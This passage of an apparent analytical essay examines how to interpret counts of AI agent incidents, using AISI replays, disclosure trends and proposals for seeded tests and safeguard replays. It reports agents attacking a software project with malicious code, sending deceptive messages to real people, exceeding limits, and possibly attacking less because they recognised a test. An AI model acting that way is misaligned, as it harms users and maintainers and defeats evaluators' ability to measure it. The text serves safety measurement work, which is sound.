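Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. If they held back because they recognised the test, they might attack more often in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The lower attack rate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the newer models would avoid.

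Even a perfectly measured attack rate is only one part of an estimate of harm:

Expected harm = runs × attack rate × chance that an attack succeeds × severity

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 similar runs and attack a software project in 200 of them. Maintainers refuse the malicious code in 180 of those runs. If half of the refused attacks would otherwise have harmed users, the maintainers averted 90 harmful attacks. If later security checks would have stopped 99% of the refused attacks anyway, the maintainers averted fewer than two. The attack rate is 20% in both cases, and the replays can't show which is closer to the truth.

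The counts also leave out severity. The 19 actions ranged from public messages to an attempted attack on a software project. Even the same malicious code could do far more damage in a program that thousands of companies rely on than in a hobby project with ten users.

The replays also recreate unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the filters against cyberattacks that companies normally include when they release models. In some of the original runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the exercise without exceeding its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Multiplying 21% by the number of tasks people give AI agents every day would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of how often agents misbehave.

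### Three ways to read the counts

The chatbot case is the best evidence for people who see caught failures as a sign of working safeguards. If 60% of replies had still been bad throughout 2025, the estimated 12 million conversations would have included 7.2 million bad replies instead of 4 million, so on these figures, improvements to the models averted about 3.2 million. Only some of those would have led anyone to harm themselves, and the calculation is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. But unlike a count of catches, it compares what happened with what would have happened at the old failure rate.

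AISI's incident supports this reading less well. The maintainer's refusal stopped the attack, but AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. The attack might have succeeded if the agent had been more persuasive or the maintainer had been tired.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) disagree in *The Watchtower Imperative*. They call the published counts "severe underestimates", because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. Some harms never reach a database, which supports their view. The growth in use also supports it, since total harm can rise even while each use becomes safer. New kinds of failure matter too, because a single case is enough to show that something can happen, as when AISI first saw an agent send deceptive messages to real people during its tests.

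This is a strong argument that there are more failures than anyone has counted, but a much weaker one that failures are increasing. The counts of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 are minimums, so the real number could have fallen. Williams and Scurrell read the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it, but better checking would also raise the count.

That possibility is the basis of the third reading, in which the counts mainly reflect effort and candour. Anthropic counted its fourth incident, from January 2026, only after staff found transcripts they had missed. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of companies that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. This suggests that press counts exaggerate how far incidents are spreading. However, incidents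 may have become more frequent at the companies that have them, since the share of those companies with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

This third reading best explains sudden jumps in developers' disclosures, because the known changes in searching and publication are large enough to produce them. But the failures themselves are still real. An attack on a software project, for example, still happened even if people know about it because of a thorough search.

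### Data that would decide between them

To compare one year with another, a developer would first have to publish its exposure, meaning how many tasks its agents carried out and how many of those gave them the chance to do harm. It would also need to estimate what share of failures it detects, with seeded tests or by comparing independent sources. Suppose a developer reports the following figures:

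| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 20 | 40 |
| Share of planted failures found | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated failures | 100 | 80 |
| Tasks run | 10 million | 40 million |
| Estimated failures per million tasks | 10 | 2 |

The number of failures found doubles from 20 to 40, although the estimated failure rate falls by four-fifths. If the detection rates were reversed, with 50% in the first year and 20% in the second, the same counts would mean that the estimated number of failures rose from 40 to 200.

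Realistic failures are hard to plant when agents behave in ways nobody has seen before. Developers also can't rely only on their own monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Planting failures to test the monitors would have missed what those people contributed.

Trends would be easier to interpret if search effort stayed constant. A developer could run last year's scan on this year's transcripts alongside its improved one. If the old scan found more failures per task, that would be better evidence of a growing hazard than a rise in the total, provided the old scan recognises new models' failures as well as it recognised earlier ones. Reviewing a random sample of the same size each month would help with common failures, but not with rare ones. At a rate of four incidents in 481 million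 transcripts, a sample of 100,000 would almost always contain none.

None of these figures would show how much harm was prevented by catching the failures. Measuring that requires an estimate for each serious event, as the NRC makes for nuclear reactors. Ezell and colleagues list what investigators would need, including logs of the agent's actions, details of the tools it used and access to the system itself. Public databases rarely have such records, because the records may contain private data or an agent's written reasoning, which companies often keep confidential.

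With those records, investigators could replay an event many times with each safeguard switched on or off. For AISI's incident, they could restore the filters that companies normally use and measure how often the agent still attacked. They could also mix similar malicious code into ordinary submissions to an unused copy of the project, and ask maintainers who did not know about the test to review them. The refusal in July would look fairly dependable if maintainers accepted one in ten of the malicious submissions, and more like luck if they accepted half.
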